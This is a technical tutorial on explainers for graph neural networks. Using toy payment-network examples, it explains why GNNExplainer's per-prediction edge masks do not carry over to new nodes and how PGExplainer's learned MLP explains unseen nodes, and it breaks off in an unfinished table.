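# Why explanations fitted to single predictions of a graph neural network do not carry over to new nodes, and what learned explainers do about it

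## What does a GNN explainer explain, and what does "inductive" mean?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Chemists treat a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and a bank can treat its payment records as a graph of accounts and transfers. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from graphs. It outputs a label or score with no explanation. A GNN explainer is a separate program that takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns the few edges that the prediction depended on.

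*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) presented the first explainer that works with any GNN on any graph task. It runs a new optimisation for every prediction it explains. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng et al., 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small network on many predictions and then applies it to new ones. The difference matters when a model in daily use keeps producing new, unexplained predictions.

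Research on explainers heavily favours two tasks, node classification and graph classification, as Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters*. GNNs also predict missing edges and continuous quantities. In node classification, as Bahi (2026) defines it in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, some nodes of a graph carry labels and the GNN predicts the labels of the rest, such as whether an account is fraudulent. In graph classification, the GNN learns from many labelled graphs and predicts the label of a new one, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. An *instance* is one prediction that needs explaining, whether for a node or for a whole graph.

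### Message passing, with numbers

A GNN computes a vector for every node, called the node's *embedding*, in rounds. Each round is one layer of the network and has three steps. First, the layer computes a message for every edge from the current vectors of the two nodes that the edge connects. Then, for every node, it aggregates the incoming messages into one vector, using a sum, a mean or another operation whose result doesn't depend on the order of the messages. Finally, it updates each node's vector by combining it with the aggregate.

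Suppose five accounts in a payment network, A to E, form a chain in which A has traded with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E. Each account starts with one number, its count of disputed payments. In this toy GNN, the message is the neighbour's number, the aggregate is the sum of the messages, and the update adds half that sum to the account's own number.

| Account | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 |
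|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 |
| B | A, C | 1 | 1 + ½ × (0 + 2) = 2 |
| C | B, D | 2 | 2 + ½ × (1 + 4) = 4.5 |
| D | C, E | 4 | 4 + ½ × (2 + 6) = 8 |
| E | D | 6 | 6 + ½ × 4 = 8 |

The second round applies the same rule to the new numbers. B has 2 and its neighbours have 0.5 and 4.5, so B ends at 2 + ½ × 5 = 4.5. If the toy GNN has two layers and flags any account that ends above 3, it flags B. A real GNN uses long vectors instead of single numbers, and learned weights and a nonlinear function instead of the fixed half. For graph classification, it also needs a readout, which merges the embeddings of all nodes into one vector.

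### The computation graph

If E's count rises from 6 to 600, D jumps to 305 after the first round, but B still ends at exactly 4.5. D's new value reaches C in the second round and would reach B only in a third, which this GNN doesn't have. In general, a GNN with L layers computes a node's embedding only from the nodes at most L steps away. This L-hop neighbourhood is the node's *computation graph*. GNNExplainer relies on the observation by Ying and colleagues that the computation graph "fully determines all the information the GNN uses" for that node.

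B's computation graph contains the edges A–B, B–C and C–D. The edge D–E lies outside it, so an explanation of B's flag doesn't need to consider D–E. Nerini and colleagues accordingly compare explainers only on edges inside the target's computation graph. In graph classification, no edges can be excluded this way, because the readout draws on every node. For the same reason, the important edges of a graph-level prediction may lie in several disconnected pieces.

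### Explanation subgraphs and edge masks

A *post-hoc* explanation leaves the trained GNN unchanged and accounts for its output afterwards. Here it is an *explanation subgraph*, a small set of edges that the explainer keeps as responsible for the prediction. (Some explainers, including GNNExplainer, also select node features.) For B, deleting only A–B lowers the final number from 4.5 to 4.25. Deleting only C–D lowers it to 3.5, and deleting only B–C lowers it to 1.25, which removes the flag. A reasonable explanation is therefore the pair B–C and C–D. The GNN flags B because B trades with C, which has disputes and trades with D, which has more. Keeping B–C alone would also preserve the flag, but only just, at 3.25. The size of an explanation is therefore partly a choice, which explainers make by penalizing size or fixing the number of edges.

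Three edges have only eight subsets, so an explainer can try them all. But M edges have 2<sup>M</sup> subsets, as Luo and colleagues point out, so thirty edges have more than a billion. Explainers avoid this search by using an *edge mask*, which assigns each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the messages along the edge by that weight. A weight of 1 leaves the edge unchanged and a weight of 0 removes it. Because the weights are continuous, GNNExplainer can adjust them by gradient descent until the masked graph reproduces the prediction with as little total weight as possible. Keeping only the edges with the largest weights then gives a subgraph.

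A weight between zero and one can add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain, a problem that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) call "introduced evidence" in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. In the toy network, a weight of 0.5 on C–D halves D's message from 4 to 2. The prediction for B is then the same as if D had two disputed payments, which it does not. Masks made only of zeros and ones avoid this problem, but they are harder to optimise because they offer no gradient.

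### Two meanings of "inductive"

The word "inductive" describes GNNs in one strand of this literature and explainers in another, and the two properties are independent.

In its older use, "inductive" describes the model. A GNN is inductive if it can make predictions for nodes that were absent from training. Many early embedding methods directly optimised a separate vector for each node, so a node that joined later had no vector without more training. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, call such methods *transductive*. Their alternative, GraphSAGE, learns functions that aggregate a node's neighbourhood and apply to any node with neighbours and features. They tested it on Reddit posts, academic papers and entire protein graphs that were absent from training. This matters in a payment network that adds accounts continuously, where, as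 Bahi notes, a transductive model needs retraining or at least rerunning each time.

The toy GNN is inductive in this sense. Suppose a new account F, with three disputed payments, joins and trades with C. After one round, F has 4, and C, which now has three neighbours, has 6. After two rounds, F has 4 + ½ × 6 = 7, and the GNN flags it without being retrained.

Luo and colleagues apply the word to the explainer, which is inductive if it can explain predictions it was not fitted to without further training. GNNExplainer is not inductive in this sense, even when the GNN it explains is inductive. Suppose that the day before F joined, an analyst ran GNNExplainer on B and obtained three weights, for A–B, B–C and C–D. F's prediction depends on F–C, B–C and C–D. The old mask has no weight for F–C, and its other two weights measure how much those edges mattered to B, which may differ from how much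 they matter to F. So the analyst has to run the optimisation again for F. B's own explanation is also out of date, because F lies two steps from B and its arrival raises B's final number from 4.5 to 5.25 through an edge that the old mask does not cover. If a thousand accounts join in a day, the GNN can score each one with the rule it already has, but GNNExplainer needs a thousand separate optimisations to explain the scores.

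A node can be new to both the GNN and the explainer, like an account opened this morning, or new only to the explainer. The second case arises when the node was in the graph throughout the GNN's training but nobody has explained its prediction yet. Several standard tests use one fixed graph, so their held-out nodes are new only to the explainer. A good score on these nodes is weaker evidence than it may seem of how well the explainer will handle accounts that open later.

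Some later papers keep the distinction explicit. *NAEx* (2025), which explains models that match nodes across two networks, gives separate results for pairs the explainer trained on and pairs given to it only after training. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023) describes INDUCE, an explainer that searches for changes to the edges that would alter a prediction. On three of the standard test graphs, its inductive version was about 15, 19 and 96 times faster than its transductive one. In monitoring tasks such as fraud detection, the graph changes constantly. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) trains one shared network to explain a GNN that detects abnormal edges. Each explanation takes 0.66 milliseconds, or about a second for a test set of 1,653 edges.

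### The standard test graphs

For most real predictions, nobody knows which edges the GNN used, so an explanation can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers therefore usually build a graph in which a small pattern of edges, a *motif*, determines the labels, train a GNN on it, and check whether the explainer recovers the motif. Ying and colleagues built four such graphs for node classification, and Luo and colleagues added BA-2motifs for graph classification. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method for generating random graphs in which well-connected nodes tend to gain more edges.

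| Dataset | Task | Construction | Size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | node | BA graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached, plus random edges | 700 nodes | 4 |
| BA-Community | node | two BA-Shapes graphs joined together, with random node features | 1,400 nodes | 8 |
| Tree-Cycles | node | binary tree with six-node cycles attached | 871 nodes | 2 |
| Tree-Grid | node | binary tree with 3-by-3 grids attached | 1,231 nodes | 2 |
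| BA-2motifs | graph | BA graphs, each with either a house or a five-node cycle | 1,000 graphs | 2 |
| MUTAG | graph | real molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium | 4,337 graphs | 2 |

In BA-Shapes, a node's class is its position at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house. The nodes have no informative features, so the GNN can predict the class correctly only from the edges around the node. If it classifies a node as the top of a house, the expected explanation is the set of edges that make up that house.

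The published dataset descriptions contain small errors. The PGExplainer paper lists 800 graphs for BA-2motifs in its text but 1,000 in its table. PyTorch Geometric's copy (*torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*) has 1,000. Tree-Cycles supposedly contains 80 cycles, but its binary tree of depth eight has 511 nodes, and the dataset's other 360 nodes are only enough for 60 six-node cycles.

MUTAG is the only dataset here that wasn't designed to test explainers, and what counts as a correct explanation is a matter of judgement. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success when GNNExplainer picked out a carbon ring along with the chemical groups NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub>, all of which chemists associate with mutagenicity. Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings are also common in non-mutagenic molecules. They therefore accept only the NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub> groups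 as motifs, and score only the mutagenic molecules, since the others have no motif to find. An explainer that highlights the ring therefore does better by Ying and colleagues' criterion than by Luo and colleagues'.

### Explanation AUC

When there is a motif, the usual score is the *explanation AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the explainer ranks a randomly chosen motif edge above a randomly chosen non-motif edge. Suppose an explainer gives three motif edges scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-motif edges scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each motif edge with each non-motif edge gives six pairs. The 0.9 edge ranks above both non-motif edges, while the 0.6 and 0.4 edges rank above only the 0.2 edge. The motif edge ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random weights score 0.5 on average.

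The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, so halving every weight would leave it at 0.67. The calculation compares the explainer's weights with the planted motif and doesn't involve running the GNN. Yuan and colleagues call motifs reasonable approximations of the truth, because a GNN may reach the right labels without relying on the motif.

### Fidelity

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and *fidelity* measures it by running the GNN again on an altered graph. Fidelity+ is the drop in the predicted probability when the explanation subgraph is removed. Fidelity− is the drop when the explanation subgraph is all that remains. Yuan and colleagues write the two, averaged over N instances, as

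$$\text{fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\right), \qquad \text{fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

where $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the GNN gives to its original label $y_i$ on graph $G_i$, the mask $m_i$ keeps only the explanation, and $1-m_i$ keeps everything else. A high fidelity+ is good, because it means that the prediction needed those edges. A low fidelity− is good, because it means that those edges nearly suffice. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reads the pair in just this way, as necessity and sufficiency.

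To calculate both for account B before F joined, we assume the toy GNN converts its final number x into a probability of fraud with the logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x−3)</sup>), which equals 0.5 at the threshold of 3. The explanation consists of the edges B–C and C–D.

| Edges left in B's computation graph | Final number | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| B–C and C–D (the explanation) | 4.25 | 0.78 |
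| A–B (everything else) | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| none | 1 | 0.12 |

Fidelity+ is 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67, and fidelity− is 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04. A cruder version checks only whether the label stays the same. Here it gives a fidelity+ of 1, because removing the explanation removes the flag, and a fidelity− of 0, because keeping only the explanation preserves it. Fidelity− is negative when the GNN is more confident with the kept edges alone than with the full graph.

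Neither number requires a motif, so fidelity works on real data where AUC does not. But a graph with edges removed may look unlike anything in the GNN's training data, and *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) traces misleading scores to this effect. Both numbers also favor larger explanations. An "explanation" of B that consists of all three edges explains nothing, yet its fidelity+ of 0.70 and fidelity− of 0 are both better than those of the two-edge answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at equal *sparsity*, the share of edges that the explanation leaves out.

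## Why does an explanation fitted to one node not carry over to another?

GNNExplainer fits a separate weight to each edge in one node's computation graph. It uses only that node's prediction to fit these weights, so they don't apply to nodes it has not yet explained.

### Deriving the mask

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation of a prediction as the subgraph that shares the most information with it. They write this as the mutual information between the predicted label Y and a subgraph $G_S$ with node features $X_S$:

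$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is the uncertainty in the GNN's label prediction given the whole computation graph, and the second term is the uncertainty given only $G_S$. H(Y) is constant because the GNN is already trained, so maximising the mutual information means finding the subgraph of size at most $K_M$ that makes the prediction least uncertain.

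A GNN can assign high probability to the wrong label, so low uncertainty is not quite the right goal. In the toy payment network, the GNN flagged account B as fraudulent. The table compares four possible explanations, using natural logarithms.

| Edges kept | Probability of fraud | Entropy | Cross-entropy with "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| B–C and C–D | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
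| A–B | 0.15 | 0.42 | 1.91 |
| none | 0.12 | 0.37 | 2.13 |

Minimising entropy would give an explanation of the fraud flag with no edges, because the GNN then assigns a fairly high probability to B *not* being fraudulent. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the predicted label, so it is low only for subgraphs that preserve the prediction. Ying and colleagues introduce it for users who want to know why the GNN predicts a certain label, and GNNExplainer optimises this version.

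There are still too many subgraphs to try, so Ying and colleagues treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently with its own probability. Ideally, they would minimise the average uncertainty (entropy) over all the random subgraphs, but they instead run the GNN once on the average graph, where each edge's weight is its probability. They justify this with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to its value at the average. This justification is weak because it requires the entropy to be a convex function of the weights, which they concede is untrue of neural networks. Even with convexity, the entropy at the average graph would be a lower bound on the average they want to minimise, although the paper calls it an upper bound. Their finding that the shortcut often led to good explanations is a better argument for it.

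The problem is now one that gradient descent can handle:

$$\min_{M}\; -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathbb{1}[y=c]\,\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\; X=X_c\big)$$

The matrix $A_c$ has a 1 for every edge in the computation graph and a 0 elsewhere, and $X_c$ holds the node features. M contains one unrestricted number, a *logit*, for every edge. The sigmoid function σ turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies $A_c$ by these weights entry by entry. The sum over the C possible labels keeps only the term for the predicted label y.

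Two penalties complete the objective. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the form that most implementations use as

$$\min_{\Omega}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(Y_v,\Phi(v;G_S(\Omega))\big) + \alpha\lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

where Ω = σ(M) is the set of weights and CE is the cross-entropy. The α term charges for total weight, which favours small explanations. The β term is the average entropy of the individual weights. It is highest when a weight is 0.5 and zero when a weight is 0 or 1, so it pushes each edge towards a clear yes or no.

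For account B, we can find the optimum by hand if we leave out the β term and set α to 0.2. The total loss is then 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 with all three edges, 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 with B–C and C–D, and 0.58 + 0.20 = 0.78 with B–C alone, so the optimum keeps B–C and C–D. With α at 0.005, the value Ying and colleagues used, the total loss is about 0.22 with all three edges and about 0.26 with B–C and C–D, so the optimum keeps all three and the final cut has to remove A–B.

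The weights start at random values that average 0.5. In each epoch, GNNExplainer runs the GNN on the masked computation graph and adjusts every logit slightly to reduce the objective. Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 epochs per explanation. They then used the highest threshold that left an explanation of at least the chosen size, which was the size of the motif on synthetic graphs and ten on real data. To explain a node's prediction, they kept only the connected piece containing that node.

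### What remains after the fit

Suppose node u has four edges, and the fit ends with logits of 3, 3, −3 and −3. The sigmoid turns these into weights of about 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, so the first two edges are the explanation. The optimisation has learned only these four logits and has not changed the GNN.

Now a node w joins the graph with six edges. As with account F earlier, the GNN can classify w at once, but GNNExplainer cannot compute weights for w's edges in the same way. It uses a sigmoid to convert each edge's logit to a weight, and it has no function that computes the logits for new edges.

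An analyst could try to guess the missing function from u. If u's two important edges lead to accounts that have both disputed payments and many trading partners, and its other two neighbours have neither, then "keep edges to accounts with disputes" and "keep edges to accounts with many partners" both fit u perfectly. But if two of w's neighbours have disputes but few partners, and three others have many partners but no disputes, the two rules select entirely different edges. The analyst can't use the four logits to choose between the rules.

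When Luo and colleagues proposed PGExplainer, they objected that GNNExplainer's explanations are "hard to generalize to other unexplained nodes". In the same passage, they objected to the computation needed for retraining and to the lack of a global view of the GNN. There are four separate claims here: a mask is undefined on new edges, a rerun requires a full optimisation, reruns can disagree, and a collection of masks contains no common rule.

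### New edges have no weight

A mask is a lookup table, and it has no values for new edges such as w's. This follows from the mask's definition, so a better optimiser would not help. A user could give every new edge a default weight, such as 0.5, but that would rank all six of w's edges equally and would not explain the prediction.

Even where two nodes share edges, as B and F did, the weights fitted to the first node describe only that node's prediction. Ying and colleagues make the same point when they criticise explanations based on attention, which some GNNs use to learn how strongly to weight each edge. An edge has the same attention weight whichever node is being explained, although it may be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. To find out whether a particular shared edge matters equally to u and w, someone would have to explain w.

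There are two exceptions. The first is the mask that GNNExplainer can also fit over node features, which selects, say, an account's age but not its country. Every node has the same list of features, so this mask can be applied to w, though it may not suit w. The second is a node whose computation graph is an exact copy of u's, features included. One can then pair up the edges and copy the mask weights across, and the GNN will give the same output with the copied mask as with the original.

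### A rerun works, but repeats the whole optimisation

GNNExplainer can explain w by fitting a new mask from scratch, because its only inputs are a trained GNN and the GNN's prediction for w. Ying and colleagues designed the method to work on any node, but a mask already fitted to one node does not transfer to another.

Fitting a new explanation to each node even has an advantage. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of explainers, points out that a per-instance explainer optimises directly on the input it has to explain, whereas a learned explainer must rely on weights from earlier training. The paper therefore recommends GNNExplainer, a per-instance method, as one of its two preferred methods for finding subgraphs that preserve a prediction.

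Each rerun of GNNExplainer needs a new optimisation. Ying and colleagues considered the computation this requires small, because their computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes. But the time adds up over a large graph. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a GNNExplainer run on the CiteSeer citation network took 39 minutes.

### Reruns can disagree

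If two nodes have identical computation graphs, the GNN gives them the same prediction, and GNNExplainer solves the same optimisation problem for both, apart from the names of the nodes. Explaining the second node is therefore equivalent to explaining the first again from a new random start. So experiments that repeat GNNExplainer on a single input also show how much its explanations would differ between identical neighbourhoods.

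The objective is not convex, so gradient descent can reach different solutions depending on where it starts. In theory, then, explanations can disagree, but evidence is needed to establish how often they do and by how much.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, ran GNNExplainer five times on Tree-Grid. They compared the six highest-weighted edges from each run using the structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges on which two graphs differ. The distance averaged 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. On molecules, the averages were closer, at 4.78 and 3.42.

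Another example comes from a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where the nodes are words. In one sentence, labeled positive, a film reviewer predicts that the film will win hearts but no Academy Awards. One run of GNNExplainer selected "definitely win some hearts" and another selected "win academy awards". The second phrase is a poor reason for a positive label, since the reviewer says that the film won't win any.

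*GNNX-BENCH* compared ten-edge explanations produced with three random seeds on six graph-classification datasets. It measured their overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. For GNNExplainer this ranged from 0.18 (roughly three shared edges out of ten) on IMDB-B, a set of film-collaboration networks, to 0.80 (roughly nine) on AIDS, a set of molecules. GNNExplainer was the least consistent of five explainers on five of the six datasets. Yet its explanations preserved the GNN's predictions about equally well from run to run, which suggests that several different subgraphs are often good enough.

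*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) also found large differences across five runs on graph-classification datasets with known explanations. On average, 36.8% of the explanation edges differed between two runs on graphs with a house-shaped motif, and 72.6% and 76.9% differed on two datasets of real molecules. The standard deviation of GNNExplainer's accuracy was 8 to 12 percentage points.

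Some of this disagreement may come from stopping the optimisation too early. The 2025 paper lists a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 epochs for its main explainers, but doesn't give separate settings for the GNNExplainer test. Adam, the standard optimiser for these methods, moves a logit by about the learning rate in each step if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Twenty steps would then change a logit by about 0.2, which moves a weight from 0.50 to only 0.55, so the random starting values could still determine much of the ranking. With Ying and colleagues' stated settings, a learning rate of 0.001 for at most 300 epochs, a logit could change by only about 0.3. In one experiment, He and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.5 to make sure that GNNExplainer converged.

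He and colleagues also give a reason to expect more agreement on nodes than on whole graphs. They prove that, for a GNN with two classes, the best weight for an edge is 1 if raising its weight always makes the predicted label more likely, and 0 if raising it always makes the label less likely. Where either condition holds, the starting point shouldn't affect which way the weight moves. They tested this on real datasets by varying edge weights from 1 to 0. The direction of the effect changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification.

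Even a fixed direction doesn't guarantee the same explanation. If twenty edges all have an optimal weight of 1 and the explanation can include only six, the choice depends on which weights happen to be slightly higher when the optimisation stops. This could account for the disagreement on Tree-Grid, although Zhao and colleagues did not test it. Of these rerun measurements, only theirs covers node classification, so the evidence is thinner for nodes than for graphs.

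*Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Tao and Tan, 2026) reports the test closest to the case of identical neighbourhoods. The test used a collection of 188 molecules, also called MUTAG but separate from the 4,337-molecule dataset. In 25 of the molecules, two nitro groups (NO<sub>2</sub>) occupy interchangeable positions, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. An explainer has no basis for preferring either group, but GNNExplainer often did. In the most extreme case, it gave one group a total weight of 3.515 and the other 1.198, a ratio of 2.93, even though the GNN's outputs on the two corresponding subgraphs were identical to the last bit.

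Xu and colleagues also swapped interchangeable parts and measured how much each explainer's weights changed. This asymmetry was 0.14 to 0.17 for GNNExplainer on this dataset and zero for PGExplainer. PGExplainer computes weights with one fixed function, so identical inputs receive identical weights. Retraining that function can still change the result, as PGExplainer's differences between seeds in *GNNX-BENCH* show.

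Differences between GNNExplainer runs rarely come from swapping interchangeable parts. Xu and colleagues found that when two runs produced different subgraphs, the subgraphs were mirror images in only 0.4% of cases. In the rest, the runs had chosen edges that were not equivalent.

Disagreement between reruns and the lack of weights for new edges are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse. *GNNX-BENCH* tested explainers after adding random edges to a graph, and found that explanations from learned explainers changed less than those from per-instance methods. It attributes this to per-instance methods' inability to generalise to unseen data, but GNNExplainer fits a new mask to the altered graph, so it doesn't need to generalise in that test. Its explanations more likely change because each mask starts from random values and because the graph itself has changed.

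### A collection of masks is not a rule

If an analyst runs GNNExplainer on a thousand nodes and stores every mask, the masks describe those thousand predictions but give no procedure for explaining the next one. Just as two rules fitted u's four edges, more than one rule will fit all the masks, however many the analyst collects, and those rules will disagree on some new node.

The masks may still be regular enough to suggest a useful rule. If nearly every node in a class has a high-weight triangle next to it, "keep the triangle" is a reasonable hypothesis. Whether such regularities exist depends on the GNN and on the quality of the masks. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which compares explainers across several GNN designs, found that explanations varied widely from node to node on a dataset of grids and houses. On another dataset, several explainers highlighted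 the house correctly but gave some irrelevant edges equally large weights. The paper advises caution because users typically inspect a model through single masks.

Noise of this kind makes a rule harder to find, and so does disagreement between reruns. If the GNN would accept either of two subgraphs, some masks will contain one and some the other, for no reason that a rule could capture. (Even perfectly consistent masks could mislead in a different way, since a fit to a known prediction may select edges that the GNN did not rely on.)

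### Prototypes by alignment

Ying and colleagues recognised that users would want to know why a GNN assigns a whole group of nodes to the same class, so they combine the nodes' separate explanations into a *prototype*, one typical explanation for the class.

The reference node is the one whose embedding is closest to the average embedding of all nodes in the class, although a user with prior knowledge can choose a different one. GNNExplainer then explains the reference node and the other nodes individually.

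The resulting subgraphs list their nodes in arbitrary orders, so their matrices can't be compared directly. For each node v, Ying and colleagues look for a matching matrix P that lines up v's explanation with that of the reference node:

$$\min_{P}\; \left|P^{T}A_vP - A^{*}\right| + \left|P^{T}X_v - X^{*}\right|$$

$A_v$ and $X_v$ are the edge weights and node features of v's explanation, and $A^*$ and $X^*$ are those of the reference explanation. Each entry of P measures how strongly a node in one subgraph corresponds to a node in the other. The first term is small when matched edges have similar weights, and the second is small when matched nodes have similar features. The matching is "relaxed" because entries can be fractions, which makes it possible to optimize P with gradient descent.

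For example, suppose both explanations consist of a central account with two trading partners, but the reference lists the central account first and v's explanation lists it last. The two 3-by-3 edge matrices then differ in four entries. A matrix P that matches the two central accounts and pairs up the partners reduces the difference to zero.

After aligning all the explanations, Ying and colleagues take the median of each edge's weights to form a prototype. If an edge has weights of 0.10, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 in five explanations, its weight in the prototype is 0.90. The one odd explanation would lower the mean to 0.75, but it has little effect on the median. They applied the method to sets of ten explanations. For mutagenic molecules, the prototype contained the NO<sub>2</sub> group, as chemists would expect. Ying and colleagues reported no score for how well prototypes represent a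 class.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are hard to align, because nodes in the same class can have noisy and quite different neighbourhoods. Alignment is also closely related to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the graphs grow. Ying and colleagues rely on explanations being small enough that an approximate matching comes close to the best one, and they call for more research on efficient methods.

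In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, the journal version of the PGExplainer paper, Luo, Zhao and colleagues object to the whole approach, calling the choice of a reference node and the alignment "ad-hoc post-analysis". GNNExplainer fits each mask independently, and the later steps can't feed corrections back into that fitting. Luo and colleagues argue that the shared motifs may therefore generalise poorly, but they present this as a likely weakness and don't test it separately.

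The objection applies, for example, when ten nodes have identical neighbourhoods and either of two edges, the left or the right, is enough to preserve the prediction for each node. Suppose GNNExplainer happens to give the left edge a weight of 0.95 and the right edge 0.05 for six of the nodes, and the reverse for the other four. Once the neighbourhoods are aligned, the median weights are 0.95 for the left edge and 0.05 for the right, so the prototype shows the left edge as typical of the class even though the GNN treats the two alike. A method that fitted all ten masks together could at least favour the same edge for every node.

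A prototype also doesn't remove the need to explain new nodes individually. GNNExplainer must first fit a mask to w, because Ying and colleagues' procedure compares a node's own explanation with the prototype. One could instead try to align the prototype with w's entire computation graph, but that graph is larger and still contains all the irrelevant edges. Ying and colleagues warn that a good solution is often hard to find with their matching method on large graphs.

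## How does PGExplainer explain nodes it was not trained on?

PGExplainer trains one small neural network that computes an edge's weight from the GNN's embeddings. A GNN that can classify a new node also computes embeddings for that node and its neighbours, and PGExplainer's network needs no other input. Using one trained function instead of a separate optimisation for each instance is called *amortisation*.

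### Computing the logits

In GNNExplainer, the logit of each edge is a free parameter. Luo and colleagues instead compute it. When PGExplainer explains node v, the logit of the edge between nodes i and j is

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_{\Psi}([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v])$$

Here $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_v$ are embeddings from the GNN's last layer before classification, and the semicolons denote concatenation into one vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network of fully connected layers with parameters Ψ. PGExplainer uses the same Ψ for every edge in every explanation.

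The formula includes $z_v$ because an edge can matter to one node's prediction and hardly at all to another's. In the toy payment network, the edge C–D lies in the computation graphs of both B and E. Deleting it lowers B's final number from 4.5 to 3.5, not far above the threshold of 3, but lowers E's only from 12 to 11.5. If the embeddings come from the full graph, a network that received only $z_C$ and $z_D$ would give C–D the same logit in both explanations. Adding $z_B$ when explaining B and $z_E$ when explaining E lets the logits differ.

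A prediction for a whole graph has no target node, so the formula for graph classification is shorter:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_{\Psi}([z_i;\, z_j])$$

Luo and colleagues' embeddings have 20 numbers each, which makes 60 inputs for node classification. A hidden layer of 64 units follows, then a single output. The hidden layer has 60 × 64 weights and 64 biases, and the output has 64 weights and one bias, for a total of 3,969 parameters. The version for graphs has 40 inputs and 2,689 parameters. (The *Supplementary Material* to the 2020 paper lists the output layer with 20 inputs, which can't be right, since the layer before it has 64 outputs.)

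These totals don't depend on the size of the graph. A mask needs one number per edge, so explaining every MUTAG molecule with GNNExplainer takes 266,894 numbers by Luo and colleagues' edge count, which seems to include each bond in both directions. For a single prediction, GNNExplainer needs fewer numbers than PGExplainer, because B's mask has only three.

The MLP's inputs have an order, so swapping i and j can change the logit even though a payment link between two accounts has no direction. The graph software libraries DGL and DIG handle this by scoring the edge both ways and averaging the two weights.

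PGExplainer scores only edges. Luo and colleagues left out node features because they considered feature selection already well studied for ordinary neural networks.

### Sampling a subgraph

Luo and colleagues start from GNNExplainer's mutual-information goal and face the same 2<sup>M</sup> candidates. Like GNNExplainer, their method treats each edge as present or absent independently of the others, which makes the explanation a *Gilbert random graph*:

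$$P(G) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} P(e_{ij})$$

The variable $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the explanation includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is now to find M probabilities rather than compare 2<sup>M</sup> subgraphs.

Treating edges as independent rules out some reasonable explanations. Suppose either of two edges is enough to preserve a prediction, so the ideal explanation contains exactly one of them. If each edge is included independently with probability 0.5, a random subgraph contains both edges a quarter of the time and neither edge a quarter of the time.

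GNNExplainer runs the GNN once on the average graph, a step that relies on a doubtful appeal to Jensen's inequality. PGExplainer avoids this by drawing random graphs and running the GNN on those. But a yes-or-no draw for each edge provides no useful gradient, because a tiny change in an edge's probability usually leaves the draw unchanged and occasionally flips it.

Luo and colleagues therefore draw a weight between 0 and 1 from the binary concrete distribution, which Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) developed in *The Concrete Distribution* as a smooth substitute for yes-or-no variables:

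$$\epsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1), \qquad \hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

All the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on the network's parameters. Once ε is sampled, the weight is a smooth function of the logit, so the gradient can pass through it. This is the *reparameterisation trick*. The *temperature* τ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1.

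For an edge with a logit of 2, the formula gives these weights:

| Temperature τ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
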